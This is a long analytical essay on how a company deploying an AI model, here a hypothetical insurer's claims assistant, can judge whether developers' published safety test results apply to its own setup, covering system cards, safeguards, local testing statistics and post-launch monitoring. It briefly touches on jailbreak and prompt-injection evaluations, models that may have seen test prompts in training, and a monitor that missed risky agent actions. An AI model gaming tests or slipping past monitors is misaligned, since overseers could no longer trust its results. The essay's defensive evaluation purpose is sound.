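A missing setting doesn't always mean the developer kept it secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states in one sentence that all the safety tests used the models' lowest reasoning settings. A program that collects scores from tables could easily miss that sentence. It could also miss the method behind Anthropic's figures for Opus 5, since Anthropic refers readers to another model's card for it. Some reasoning models don't let customers set a temperature, so there may be nothing to report.

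The check is also too lenient in one way. A record passes if it gives the temperature and the maximum answer length, even if nobody outside has the prompts. The insurer therefore might not be able to rerun all of the 3.5% of combinations that passed.

The completeness figure needs the most caution. A score of 10.7% equals three of the 28 fields, and Reuel and colleagues had an Auto-BenchmarkCards description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. Since two-thirds of the benchmarks had no description, the median score almost certainly comes from one of them. It probably depends more on how many benchmarks had automatic descriptions than on how well their creators had documented them. Even a filled field may leave out something important, because Auto-BenchmarkCards checks its descriptions for accuracy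 but not thoroughness.

The 98.2% figure depends on how well the software matches the different names that organisations often use for the same model or benchmark. When the researchers checked samples by hand, the software had handled 98.3% of model names and 86.7% of metric names correctly, but only 77.4% of benchmark names. If it fails to connect two names for one benchmark, two organisations' results will look like separate tests with one reporter each, and the 98.2% will be too high. If it merges two different benchmarks, it will produce false disagreements between results.

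Some of the reported disagreements are large. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The 5% threshold is also the same for small and large benchmarks, although chance alone produces bigger gaps on small ones.

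The 51.9% is also based on few cases. About 900 model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and only 7.2% of them, about 65, showed a gap above the threshold. For many of the others, the parties presumably reported no common metric. A deployer can conclude that two published scores for the same model may differ a lot, but not that half of all published scores are wrong.

Safety benchmarks were more likely than others to have independently reported results. The developer was the only source of results for 0.8% of safety benchmark pairs, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. However, few outsiders can report a second figure for the private tests in a system card. The collection also contains only what people contributed or programs found, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and large models relative to everything that developers publish.

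The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the main finding, that fewer than half of public scores include even the two basic settings, is probably right. It would be wrong only if correcting these errors recovered settings for tens of thousands of results.

### A count of releases in China

A deployer may find that the developer has published no safety results for the model it wants to use. SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, looked for such results among 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found them for 31 models (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure that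 the firm could not match to a specific model.

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and a subject such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the result could be a number or a substantive conclusion, but not a general statement that a company had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it. The 857 releases consisted of 741 product models and 116 research models.

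SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published results only for the largest would count as having covered one release in eight. This rule lowers the percentage but suits deployers, because if the insurer chose the smallest size to save money, it would have no safety result for that model.

The count has limits that matter to a buyer. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, emphasises that the count covers only published results, so the companies may have tested many more models privately. SemiAnalysis also warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because they divide their releases into versions and sizes in different ways. It gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish cards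 for some major models, but counting every small or specialised release might give them a low percentage too. The count also goes back to 2021, so the share among recent releases could be quite different.

More specifically, SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This allows a more useful comparison with American cards, though an insurer would still care more about leaks of customers' records.

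Publishing more results does not make them good evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), expert reviewers assessed what leading companies disclosed about safety. xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai had shared more about how they assess risk since the previous edition. But the index's reviewers thought companies were not testing external validity adequately and that the companies' own external reviewers were not truly independent.

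### Results with and without safeguards

Even when a published result is for the model a deployer uses, the model may have been tested with different safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of the most advanced models should test each model with and without its safeguards, which they call mitigations, and report both results. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do if they failed, and testing with them shows how it behaves while they work. The paper was published through FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety.

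Either result can mislead when it appears alone. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests with their safeguards on. With the safeguards off, the first does so 2% of the time and the second 60%. If a share b of requests gets past the safeguards, the overall rate is

R = (1 − b) × rate with safeguards + b × rate without safeguards

If b is 5%, the first model's rate rises only to 1.05%, while the second's rises to 3.95%. A card showing only the 1% figure would make the models look equally safe. The second model would look unusable if the card showed only the 60% figure, although its safeguards stop nearly all the harm as long as they work.

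In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, did not use standard methods and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. Newer system cards include tests of models without safeguards, but may still not let readers compare the two versions directly. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, for instance, reports results for a helpful-only version and the ordinary model, but from different tests.

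The argument is mainly about regulators. Bowen and colleagues want developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, and to meet minimum standards for what they tell the public. Deployers have their own reason to want both, because the safeguards they get depend on how they obtain the model. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Safeguard | Developer's chat product | API | Downloaded model |
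|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Present | Present | Present, unless someone retrains the model |
| Developer's system prompt | Present | Usually absent | Absent |
| Filters on the developer's servers | Usually present | Depends on the developer and the contract | Absent |

An insurer that downloads a model's parameters and runs them on its own computers should therefore ignore a result that relied on the developer's filters, or build similar filters and test them. An insurer that uses the API should ask which filters apply to its account. The labels "with safeguards" and "without safeguards" aren't enough to answer that question, because there may be several layers and a test can include only some of them, as Anthropic's API figure for Opus 5 did.

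The mistake can also make a model seem more dangerous than it will be. OpenAI's cyber results for GPT-6 Astra came from tests with special access. They are relevant to governments worried about stolen models or failed safeguards, but an insurer relying on them would overestimate what a customer could get its assistant to do.

### A system card, read for the insurer

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card update published on October 7, covers two models that are faster and cheaper than Astra. It reports tests of jailbreaks over several turns, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), hallucinations and whether the models obey restrictions. All of these could matter to a claims assistant. Before using any of the scores, the insurer's risk team should check whether they are for the model it would call.

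The model names alone don't show whether the October scores apply to the model the insurer would use. OpenAI had already released Sol and Luna in September and listed their API prices in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. The October release applied to chat in ChatGPT, where paying users get Sol and others get Luna. The Indian Express' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 with visuals, interactive features and faster responses* reports that the models behind two other OpenAI products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, did not change. So two versions of Sol were apparently in use at once, and the insurer should ask OpenAI which one its API calls would reach. If they would reach the September version, the October scores are evidence about a closely related model.

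The risk team could then take two claims about the new release. According to The Indian Express, the model is more resistant to attempts to get round its safeguards over several turns. OpenAI also trained it to recognise its limitations better and to tell users when it lacks the information or tools to answer. Each claim leaves the team with questions to take to the card:

| | Resisting attempts over several turns | Admitting its limits |
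|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated with the claim | The release and the product (chat in ChatGPT) | The release and the product (chat in ChatGPT) |
| Conditions missing from the claim | Length and number of conversations, who played the attacker, attempts allowed, filters, reasoning setting, the older model used for comparison | Number and type of tasks, which tools were unavailable, system prompt, reasoning setting, scoring rule |
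| What the insurer can conclude | OpenAI considers the new model an improvement on an earlier one | OpenAI trained for this behaviour |
| What it cannot conclude | How often an attack on its own assistant would succeed | How often the model admits that it cannot answer |

The claim about limitations describes training, so SemiAnalysis would not have counted it as a safety result. The obvious places to look for rates to support the two claims are the card's "Multiturn Jailbreak Evaluations" and "Broken Search Tool" tests. The insurer should check that a rate for a broken search tool measures the problem it has in mind. Its assistant will look up a customer's policy in the insurer's own database, not on the web, and a wrong record may be harder for a model to detect than a search error.

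A deployer has reason to ask which reasoning setting the safety tests used. For the August card, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings, because most use of the models is at those settings, and its capability tests at the highest. If it did the same in October, the safety scores apply to answers produced with little reasoning. An insurer that let the model reason for longer about complicated claims could not tell from those scores whether the extra reasoning made it safer.

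Scores can also change after publication. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's figures on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The same day, it noted in the card that it had updated some alignment tests and that newer results were in an appendix. Someone comparing Sol with Astra could therefore have used an Astra figure from an outdated test. The risk team should record the date it copied a figure and check the card's change log before relying on the figure.

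The card may also go out of date before the insurer finishes its review. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers newer versions of Astra and Sol, appeared on November 17, less than six weeks after the October update. The October card would still be more relevant if the insurer kept using the older Sol, but switching to the new version would mean going through the same questions again.

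### What readers have told researchers

Between February and April 2026, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who work with test results. The paper's abstract and limitations section give the number of interviews as 10, but the main text gives it as 12, and a table describes 12 people. Of those in the table, six worked in industry, four in government and two in civil society or academia. Seven were in North America, three in Europe and two in Asia.

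The interviewers asked people what they were trying to decide when they looked at results, what information they needed and what was usually missing. They also had people think aloud while using the Evaluation Cards site. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test. All the policy specialists wanted to know who had reported a result, and said that people in policy need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details. These preferences led to the site's two views.

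Feedback on the site was mostly positive, and one participant called the time it saved "huge". This is weak evidence that the site helps readers reach correct conclusions, because the researchers found participants through their own networks and asked them about a tool the researchers had built. People can also enjoy using a tool without understanding the results better.

The study doesn't describe any of the 12 as choosing a model for an organisation's product. Several of them tested models at companies, and some of that testing may have informed purchases, but the study doesn't treat deployers as a separate group. The three typical users of the site it describes are a technical evaluator, a policy actor and a model developer. The insurer's risk team could use the summary view, but it mainly needs to know whether a result is good enough for a particular deployment, and Reuel and colleagues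 deliberately leave that judgement to the reader.

Plain language can also change what a measure seems to mean. The study defines completeness as the share of documentation fields with an entry, while *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, describes it as whether evaluators tested the relevant risk areas at all. A mathematics benchmark could have all 28 fields filled without testing privacy. A risk team that has read only the guide might see the high completeness score and believe that someone had tested for privacy leaks. User testing could show whether people make this mistake, and Reuel and colleagues plan more of it now that the site is public. The guide is clearer about blanks, which it tells readers to treat as "not reported" and never as a low score.

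In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people whose position is much closer to the insurer's. Downstream developers build software on models that others have trained, so they are deployers or work for them. The researchers interviewed 16 of these developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86 practitioners, and compared the concerns they heard with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI.

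The participants were generally well aware of safety problems, including leaked data, biased outputs and misuse. But their precautions varied widely and were often inadequate early in a project, when they were preparing and choosing a model. That is when a system card should be most useful. Participants complained about poor documentation, gaps in their own knowledge and a lack of concrete guidance. Gao and colleagues recommend better documentation from model developers and a practical safety checklist for people who build on their models.

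These findings suggest that the insurer's difficulty is common, though they may not describe insurers well. The researchers recruited most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, where people download models and often adapt them. A large company that buys API access, by contrast, has lawyers, a procurement department and a contract with the developer. The survey questions came from the interviews, so the survey could show how common the interviewees' concerns were but was unlikely to reveal others.

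Poor documentation also may not be the main reason for inadequate precautions, because a team under pressure to launch could ignore an excellent system card. Gao and colleagues relied on people's reports about their own work. Separating the two explanations would require giving similar teams documents of different quality and comparing their decisions.

Very little evidence shows which formats help AI deployers understand safety results. Reuel and colleagues collected opinions about a tool, and Gao and colleagues collected accounts of practice. Neither team gave groups of deployers the same safety result in different formats and measured which group understood it better. Developers still have to choose how to present results. In the change log for Astra's card, OpenAI records that it removed a plot comparing two measures "to reduce confusion". Removing the plot may well have helped, but the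 stated reason is a judgement about readers rather than a measurement of their understanding.

### A format that medicine has tested

Medical researchers have run such an experiment. American magazine advertisements for prescription drugs came with a page of small print, called the brief summary, that listed side effects but often did not show how well the drug worked. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed a replacement, the drug facts box, which is a short table of what happened to people who took the drug and to people who did not. They tested it on American adults in two randomised trials, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2009. In both trials, one group received real advertisements with the brief summary, and the other received the same advertisements with a facts box instead.

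The first trial used advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other. In the group given the facts box, 70% recognised that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the group given the brief summary. In the facts box group, 68% said they would take the better drug if both were free, compared with 31% of the other group.

The second trial used drugs that help prevent heart attacks and strokes, including a statin. Of the participants given the facts box, 72% correctly stated how much the statin reduced the risk. Of those given the brief summary, only 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

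These effects are very large, and they show that an official document can contain a lot of information and still leave most readers with the wrong idea. A similar box for an AI model could show, for each type of input, how many times out of 1,000 the model fails with and without safeguards, next to the same counts for the previous model.

A similar box might not work as well for AI test results. The trials of the drug facts box tested only four advertisements, and the participants were members of the public making imaginary choices, whereas a deployer's staff may already know how to read a table. The drug facts box also drew on clinical trials that had compared each drug with an alternative and counted the same outcomes in both groups. Published AI results often lack such a comparison. A clear box could even do harm if it made the insurer more confident in a 0.8% rate that doesn't apply to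 its own mix of conversations.

Researchers could easily design an experiment on deployers. They could randomly give risk and procurement staff either an ordinary system card or the same card with a one-page box, and give both groups the insurer's deployment mix. They could then ask questions with known answers, such as what failure rate to expect with that mix and whether the test covered attached documents. If 30% of staff answered correctly with the ordinary card and 50% with the box, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly twice as many people as answered Gao and colleagues' survey, but a developer with thousands of business customers could probably recruit them.

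## How a deployer can judge whether a finding transfers

Until someone runs that experiment, deployers have to work with system cards as they are. The insurer's risk team can still learn a good deal about whether the published 0.8% applies to its claims assistant. The work has six steps, roughly in order of cost:

1. State the decision and the safety claim it rests on.
2. Compare the test conditions with the deployment, one by one.
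3. Reweight the published rates to the deployment mix, if the developer reports them by type.
4. Rerun a small public part of the developer's test, first under the reported conditions and then with one change at a time.
5. Test the finished system on local cases.
6. Deploy, restrict or test further, and then monitor.

### Stating the decision and the claim

"Is the model safe?" is too vague to test. The insurer must decide whether the assistant may answer all claimants, in several languages, with access to their records and attached documents. Suppose the team would accept this if fewer than 3% of harmful requests got an unsafe response and the assistant never showed one customer another customer's record.

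Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives voluntary guidance on choosing such limits in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody moves them to suit the results. A team may revise a threshold afterwards, but only with evidence and a written record. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. The insurer's rule about other customers' records would be a hard gate. For other harms, a deployer can compare the system with people doing the same work, with similar products or with its own previous version. The insurer could get its 3% by having claims staff respond to the same kinds of request and counting how often they give improper help.

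The team should also decide in advance what it will do after each possible result. If it plans to test 400 harmful requests, it can use Wilson's method, a common alternative to Clopper and Pearson's, to calculate a 95% interval for every possible number of failures. With five failures or fewer, the whole interval lies below 3%, and the team can deploy. With 19 or more, the whole interval lies above 3%, and the team should restrict the assistant. With 6 to 18, the interval includes 3%, and the team should test more. If the true rate were 2.8%, the team would expect about 11 failures and would probably need more testing. Showing that a rate of 2.8% is below 3% would take about 26,000 cases, so a threshold that close to the expected rate is of little practical use.

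NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a more general way to plan tests around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft's four stages produce "Events" and "Tools", which generate data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. For the insurer, an Event might be a simulated claims call, a Tool might be the form reviewers fill in afterwards, and a Block might cover privacy. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the approach as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

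NIST illustrates the method with an invented example, which shows how to use it but not whether it leads to better decisions. NIST accepted comments on the draft until October 6, 2026, and asked whether the framework was useful and flexible enough. For now, the insurer could use the framework to plan its tests, but following it would not be evidence of safety.

### Comparing the conditions

The team next lists the conditions of the developer's test beside its own. It marks a difference harmless if it has good reason to think the difference cannot raise the failure rate, and harmful if the difference probably raises the rate or lets failures go uncounted. Everything else is unknown. For the insurer, the list might look like this:

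| Condition | Developer's test | Insurer's assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated version | Same dated version | Harmless |
| Developer's filters | Off | On | Harmless |
| Conversation length | 5% long | 50% long | Harmful |
| Language | 5% not in English | 30% not in English | Harmful |
| Attempts | One per request | Callers can try again | Harmful |
| Scoring rule | Counts help with a requested harm | Must also count disclosures nobody asked for | Harmful |
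| Tools | None | Opens customers' records | Harmful |
| System prompt | None | Insurer's rules | Unknown |
| Documents | None | Photographs and repair bills | Unknown |
| People asking | Developer's policy staff | Claimants, and occasionally fraudsters | Unknown |

Whether a difference between the test and the deployment matters depends on the claim. Adding filters that the test lacked doesn't weaken a claim that the assistant rarely gives unsafe responses, but it might weaken a claim that the assistant rarely turns away honest customers. Differences in the scoring rule are easy to overlook, but Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, and this explained much of the gap between their results.

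The insurer should not mark its system prompt harmless just because it wrote the prompt to make the assistant safer. A prompt that worked on one model may not work on another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of setting up three models, using 180 transcripts in all. One set-up told the model to help users check its answers, and coders who did not know which set-up they were reading scored that help from 0 to 2. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. With only 15 transcripts for each combination of model and set-up, the study could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, but such a large gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

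Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a model's alignment should publish an "alignment profile" instead of a single score. The profile would contain evidence about the model, about how it behaves in conversation with users, and about how that behaviour changes with the scaffold. It would also state which deployed configurations the evidence supports. This statement would save the insurer the most work, because the insurer could check it against its own table.

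The profile is still a proposal. Its support comes from the 180 transcripts and a review of 16 benchmarks, none of which scored whether an answer helped the user verify it. Neither source shows that deployers who receive a profile make better decisions. Much of the profile also concerns how well a model clarifies requests and keeps track of a conversation, but the insurer is more worried about leaks.

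Carmakers have used something similar to the scope statement for years. A chipmaker may design a safety-related part before it knows which car will contain it. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to write down what it assumed about the car, for instance that another component will cut the power within a certain time after a fault signal. The carmaker then checks these assumptions of use against its design. If one of them is false, the companies have to change the part or the car, or show that the system is safe anyway.

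A model developer could write a similar list, saying that the results hold for this dated version, called through the API, for single text messages in seven languages, without tools. They do not hold if the customer retrains the model or lets it read documents from strangers. Chipmakers routinely include such assumptions in their safety manuals, a practice much older than the proposals for AI. But engineers usually know which properties of a car affect a chip, while nobody has a complete list of what affects a language model. The insurer could therefore meet every assumption and still get a different failure rate.

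### Rerunning a small part of the test

Reweighting for conversation length and language raised the insurer's estimate from 0.8% to 2.8%, but it cannot account for the system prompt, tools or documents, because the developer tested none of them.

Suppose the developer has published 200 of its prompts, a random sample of the full set. The team starts by running them under the reported conditions, with no system prompt, tools or documents. If the true failure rate is 0.8%, the team should see one or two failures, and there is only about a 2% chance of five or more. Five or more failures would therefore suggest that the team has a different model version, different settings or a stricter scorer, and it should find out which before going on.

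This run mainly checks the team's equipment. A result of zero would be weak evidence about the model, because a model with a true rate of 0.8% would still produce it about 20% of the time, and the model may have seen the published prompts in training.

The team then adds its own conditions one at a time and runs the same 200 prompts after each addition. These are invented results:

| Set-up | Unsafe responses out of 200 |
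|---|---|
| Developer's reported conditions | 2 |
| Insurer's system prompt added | 3 |
| Access to invented customer records added | 3 |
| An ordinary repair bill attached to each request | 11 |

Because the team runs the same prompts with and without the repair bill, it can see which responses changed. Suppose nine went from safe to unsafe with the bill attached, and one went the other way. If the bill made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The team should still run each prompt several times in both set-ups, because some responses would change between identical runs.

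The experiment does not show whether documents would cause the same trouble alone or only in combination with the system prompt or the records. The team can test this by attaching the bill without the other additions. It should also check the logs to confirm that the system prompt reached every call to the model, since a scaffold dropped it in Gringras's pilot.

### Finding local cases

The public prompts may contain nothing about insurance, so the insurer also needs its own test cases. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. These are rules of thumb for covering a subject, and samples of this size are too small to establish a low failure rate. Zero failures in 50 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, and zero in 200 with a rate of 1.5%.

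Suppose the team decides on 400 harmful requests in the same proportions as its deployment mix. Ideally it would take them from past calls, but if only one request in 100 is harmful, it would have to search about 40,000 to find them. So staff will have to write most of the requests themselves.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a Singapore pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model, and the application had to be in use or intended for use. Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Most projects used a few hundred test cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

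One participant was a European insurer with a road safety chatbot for the public. Verify AI, which tested the chatbot, had a language model generate representative questions from the chatbot's source document. Changi General Hospital was testing software that summarises medical reports and had old patient records to use, but somebody had to annotate them again before software could score the results. For Changi Airport's chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI invented types of traveller with help from airport staff, then used a model to produce many questions from each type.

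Test cases written for a particular service can reveal problems that public tests miss. IMDA describes a test of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service whose AI agent checks suspected scams that people send through WhatsApp. The testing firm Advai began with public sets of attacks, including 300 prompts from one set and 100 from another. It then had people write 386 more, with doctored content and the subtle changes that scammers make. IMDA concludes that the tests written for CheckMate were essential for finding weaknesses peculiar to the service.

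The pilot shows that local testing is practical for quite different organisations. The foundation wanted to learn how deployers designed and ran their tests, and the organisers did not ask to see the results, so the pilot does not show how well the tests predicted failures in use.

### A local result of 6%

The insurer's team runs its 400 cases through the finished assistant, with its system prompt, tools and sample documents. The scorer marks 24 responses as unsafe:

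| Type of input | Cases | Failures expected from the developer's rates | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn English | 80 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Long conversations | 200 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Other languages | 120 | 4.8 | 9 |
| Total | 400 | 11.2 | 24 |

The failure rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 8.8% (the Clopper-Pearson method puts the lower end at 3.9%). The interval excludes both the published 0.8% and the 2.8% from reweighting, and lies above the team's 3% threshold. The 24 failures are also more than the 19 that the team had decided would lead to restrictions.

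The evidence against applying the 2.8% to the insurer's set-up is weaker than it looks, because the developer's test found only a few failures and its estimate has its own margin of error of about two points. The two estimates differ by 3.2 points, with an approximate interval from 0.1 to 6.3. The developer's rates therefore probably do not carry over to the insurer's set-up, but chance could explain most of the gap. The team can make its decision without settling this, because it is comparing the local rate with the threshold, not with the developer's figure.

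Scoring errors could produce a false alarm. If the true rate of unsafe responses were 2.8%, a scorer that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 3.6% of safe responses would flag about 6% of all responses. IMDA warns that a poor test result sometimes comes from a faulty AI judge. The team should have people read all 24 flagged responses. If eight were safe, the rate would fall to 4%, with an interval from 2.5% to 6.4%, which would no longer exclude 2.8% or 3%.

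The team also has to read some of the 376 responses that the scorer passed. If it read a random 100 of them and found one unsafe, the best estimate would be about four missed failures among the 376, which would bring the rate back up to 5%. A team that checked only the flagged responses could lower the rate but never raise it, which would bias the result in the assistant's favour.

A fair comparison with the developer's rate also requires the developer's scoring rule. Suppose six of the 24 were disclosures of personal details that nobody had requested. They matter to the insurer, but the developer would not have counted them. Without them the rate is 4.5%, which could easily differ from 2.8% by chance. The team should report both counts, using the developer's rule to judge whether the published rate transfers and its own rule to decide whether to launch.

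The choice of cases may matter even more. Claims staff asked to write harmful requests will tend to remember the most cunning callers. If their cases are harder than real harmful requests, 6% overstates the risk, and a larger sample of such cases would not correct this. The interval covers only the random error from testing a sample of them. If the staff found 50 harmful requests in old call records, they could test these separately. This would give only a rough rate, but a large gap between the two rates would show that the written cases were unrepresentative.

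Similar cases also make the interval too narrow. Suppose the staff wrote ten versions of each of 40 basic requests. If results within each group of ten had a correlation of 0.1, the 400 cases would contain about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 3.5% and 10.1%, which is still above the threshold.

The 6% does not identify a cause, because the insurer changed the system prompt, tools, documents and type of request all at once. The rerun suggests only that the documents may be the cause. The team can look for the cause by examining what happened inside the assistant, which IMDA calls component testing. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve judged the final summaries and also compared the facts the model had extracted with a correct list. It then used a standard decision tree to work out what recommendation those facts implied.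 The insurer could similarly check which record the assistant opened, what it read from the repair bill and whether its answer followed from that information.

The 6% rate applies to harmful requests, not to all conversations. If one request in 100 is harmful, a 6% rate implies about 60 unsafe responses to harmful requests in every 100,000 responses, compared with 28 at the reweighted rate. To learn how often the assistant opens the wrong file for an honest customer, the team needs a separate set of ordinary claims. If the assistant opened no wrong files in 200 of those claims, it would pass the hard gate only in the sense that the team knew of no failure, because the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

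### Restricting the assistant, and then watching it

If people confirm the 24 failures, the team should not launch the assistant as planned. It could instead release a more limited version that answers short questions in English about what a policy covers and passes everything else to staff. This version would not open records or read attachments.

The local evidence for this version is weak, because one failure in 80 cases is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 6.7%. But the restriction makes the deployment more like the developer's test, which had only nine failures in 1,800 responses to single-turn English requests. The developer's result is therefore a fairly good guide to the restricted version, though it was a poor guide to the full assistant. A deployer who finds a harmful difference between the test and the deployment can either test its effect or remove it.

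Meanwhile, the team can try to fix the full assistant and test it again. The retest needs new cases, because repairs made in response to the first 400 could help with little beyond those cases. Under the rule the team set at the start, the assistant would pass if it failed five or fewer of 400 new cases.

After launch, a random sample is an inefficient way to look for failures. Among 500 of the full assistant's responses to users, the team would expect only about five to be answers to harmful requests, and would probably see no unsafe response. It would do better to check every conversation in which the assistant opens a record or a filter flags a possibly harmful request, plus a smaller random sample to catch what the filter misses. IMDA recommends testing again at scheduled intervals, when users report problems that the tests did not cover, and after any significant change to the model,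 system prompt, architecture or connected systems. A small subset of the original tests may be enough for a routine check, but a significant change calls for repeating the full set.

The team can learn from a failure only if its records show what happened. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a way to score whether the record of a test run is good enough to support a particular decision. Solozobov's software checks for twelve kinds of evidence, including the exact model version, the prompt and scaffold, the tools and permissions, the raw messages, the identity of the scorer, and any errors. Each item scores 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if missing, and the overall score is the average. The software also gives one of three verdicts: "insufficient", "conditional" or "sufficient-for-named-decision". A gap in an essential item, such as the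 model version, rules out the top verdict however high the average.

Solozobov, an independent researcher, tried it on four existing records and ran no new models. Two were public records of real agents at work, one was a real log from testing software that used a mock model, and one was a synthetic example. Their scores were 0.458, 0.458, 0.667 and 0.833, and none received the top verdict. The two records that scored 0.458 had different gaps. One did not identify a scorer, while the other did but had a less complete record of messages and tool calls. A score therefore has to come with a list of what is missing.

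Nobody has shown that the twelve items are the right ones, and Solozobov says that his sets of required evidence are asserted rather than validated. A high score means only that the record is fairly complete, and a complete record can document a dangerous assistant. The insurer can still use the list to decide what to log. It can also use a related check in the same software, which tests whether a monitor scored every step in which an agent used a risky tool. In Solozobov's invented example, a payments agent took three such steps and the monitor missed two of them, a transfer and a deletion, so the check blocked the release even though the record named a monitor.

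### Who should do the testing?

A large insurer can spend 100 hours on testing, but a small broker may have nobody who knows how to test. Free software helps with part of the testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run IMDA's tests in Moonshot, an open-source tool. The user connects the application, chooses a risk such as data disclosure, sets the number of prompts and supplies access to an AI judge. Moonshot then returns a grade from A to E.

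An A grade would be reassuring only about the kinds of disclosure the test covered. IMDA lists no standard benchmark for data leakage, because the risk depends on the sensitive data each application can reach. A broker would still have to write test cases about its own customers' files, and somebody would have to check the judge's scoring.

Small deployers can also share the work of testing. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, runs Litmus, a service other agencies use to test their applications. According to IMDA, it has 1,600 prompts in categories such as security, specialised advice and political content. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses, but a single failure on some high-stakes subjects warrants investigation whatever the overall score. The insurer's 94% would fall just below that threshold, though its interval includes 95%. An insurers' association could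 offer a similar service with prompts about claims, fraud and medical records. It would have to replace the prompts regularly, because vendors would learn to pass them.

A deployer can also hire outside testers. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes its test of a search assistant for Singapore Airlines, carried out with IMDA so that others could reuse the method. Resaro praises independent testers and has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells testing, but a published method reduces the work for the next company with a similar assistant.

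A second objection to local tests is that they miss rare harms, which more skill and money would not fix. If the insurer found no failures in 400 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 0.75%. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that both of Singapore's publications state. With 10,000, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63%.

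Automated testing can cover that many cases, and two of the pilot's testing firms used tens or even hundreds of thousands. But if 0.01% of responses are failures, a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

The insurer can often deal with a rare and serious harm better by making it impossible than by measuring it. If the claims system checks a caller's identity and gives the assistant only that caller's file, the assistant cannot read out anyone else's, however the model behaves. The team then has to test an ordinary access control, which it can do far more conclusively than testing a language model. Access controls cannot prevent every harm, such as bad advice about a policy the assistant is supposed to discuss.

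The most serious objection to expecting deployers to test everything themselves is that it is unfair. If deployers accept that expectation, developers have less reason to publish useful results. The testing would also take a lot of time. If it took each of 1,000 companies 75 hours, the total would be 75,000 hours, partly used to answer the same questions about the same model.

The testing should therefore be divided to avoid repeating work. A developer can measure once how a model's failure rate changes with language, conversation length, common tools and attached documents, and publish the rates for everyone. Only the insurer knows its customers, records and rules, so it should pay to test those. The insurer can ask the developer about many of the entries marked unknown in its table, and make the answers a condition of its contract. A small broker has less bargaining power, which is a good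 argument for requiring developers to publish this information.

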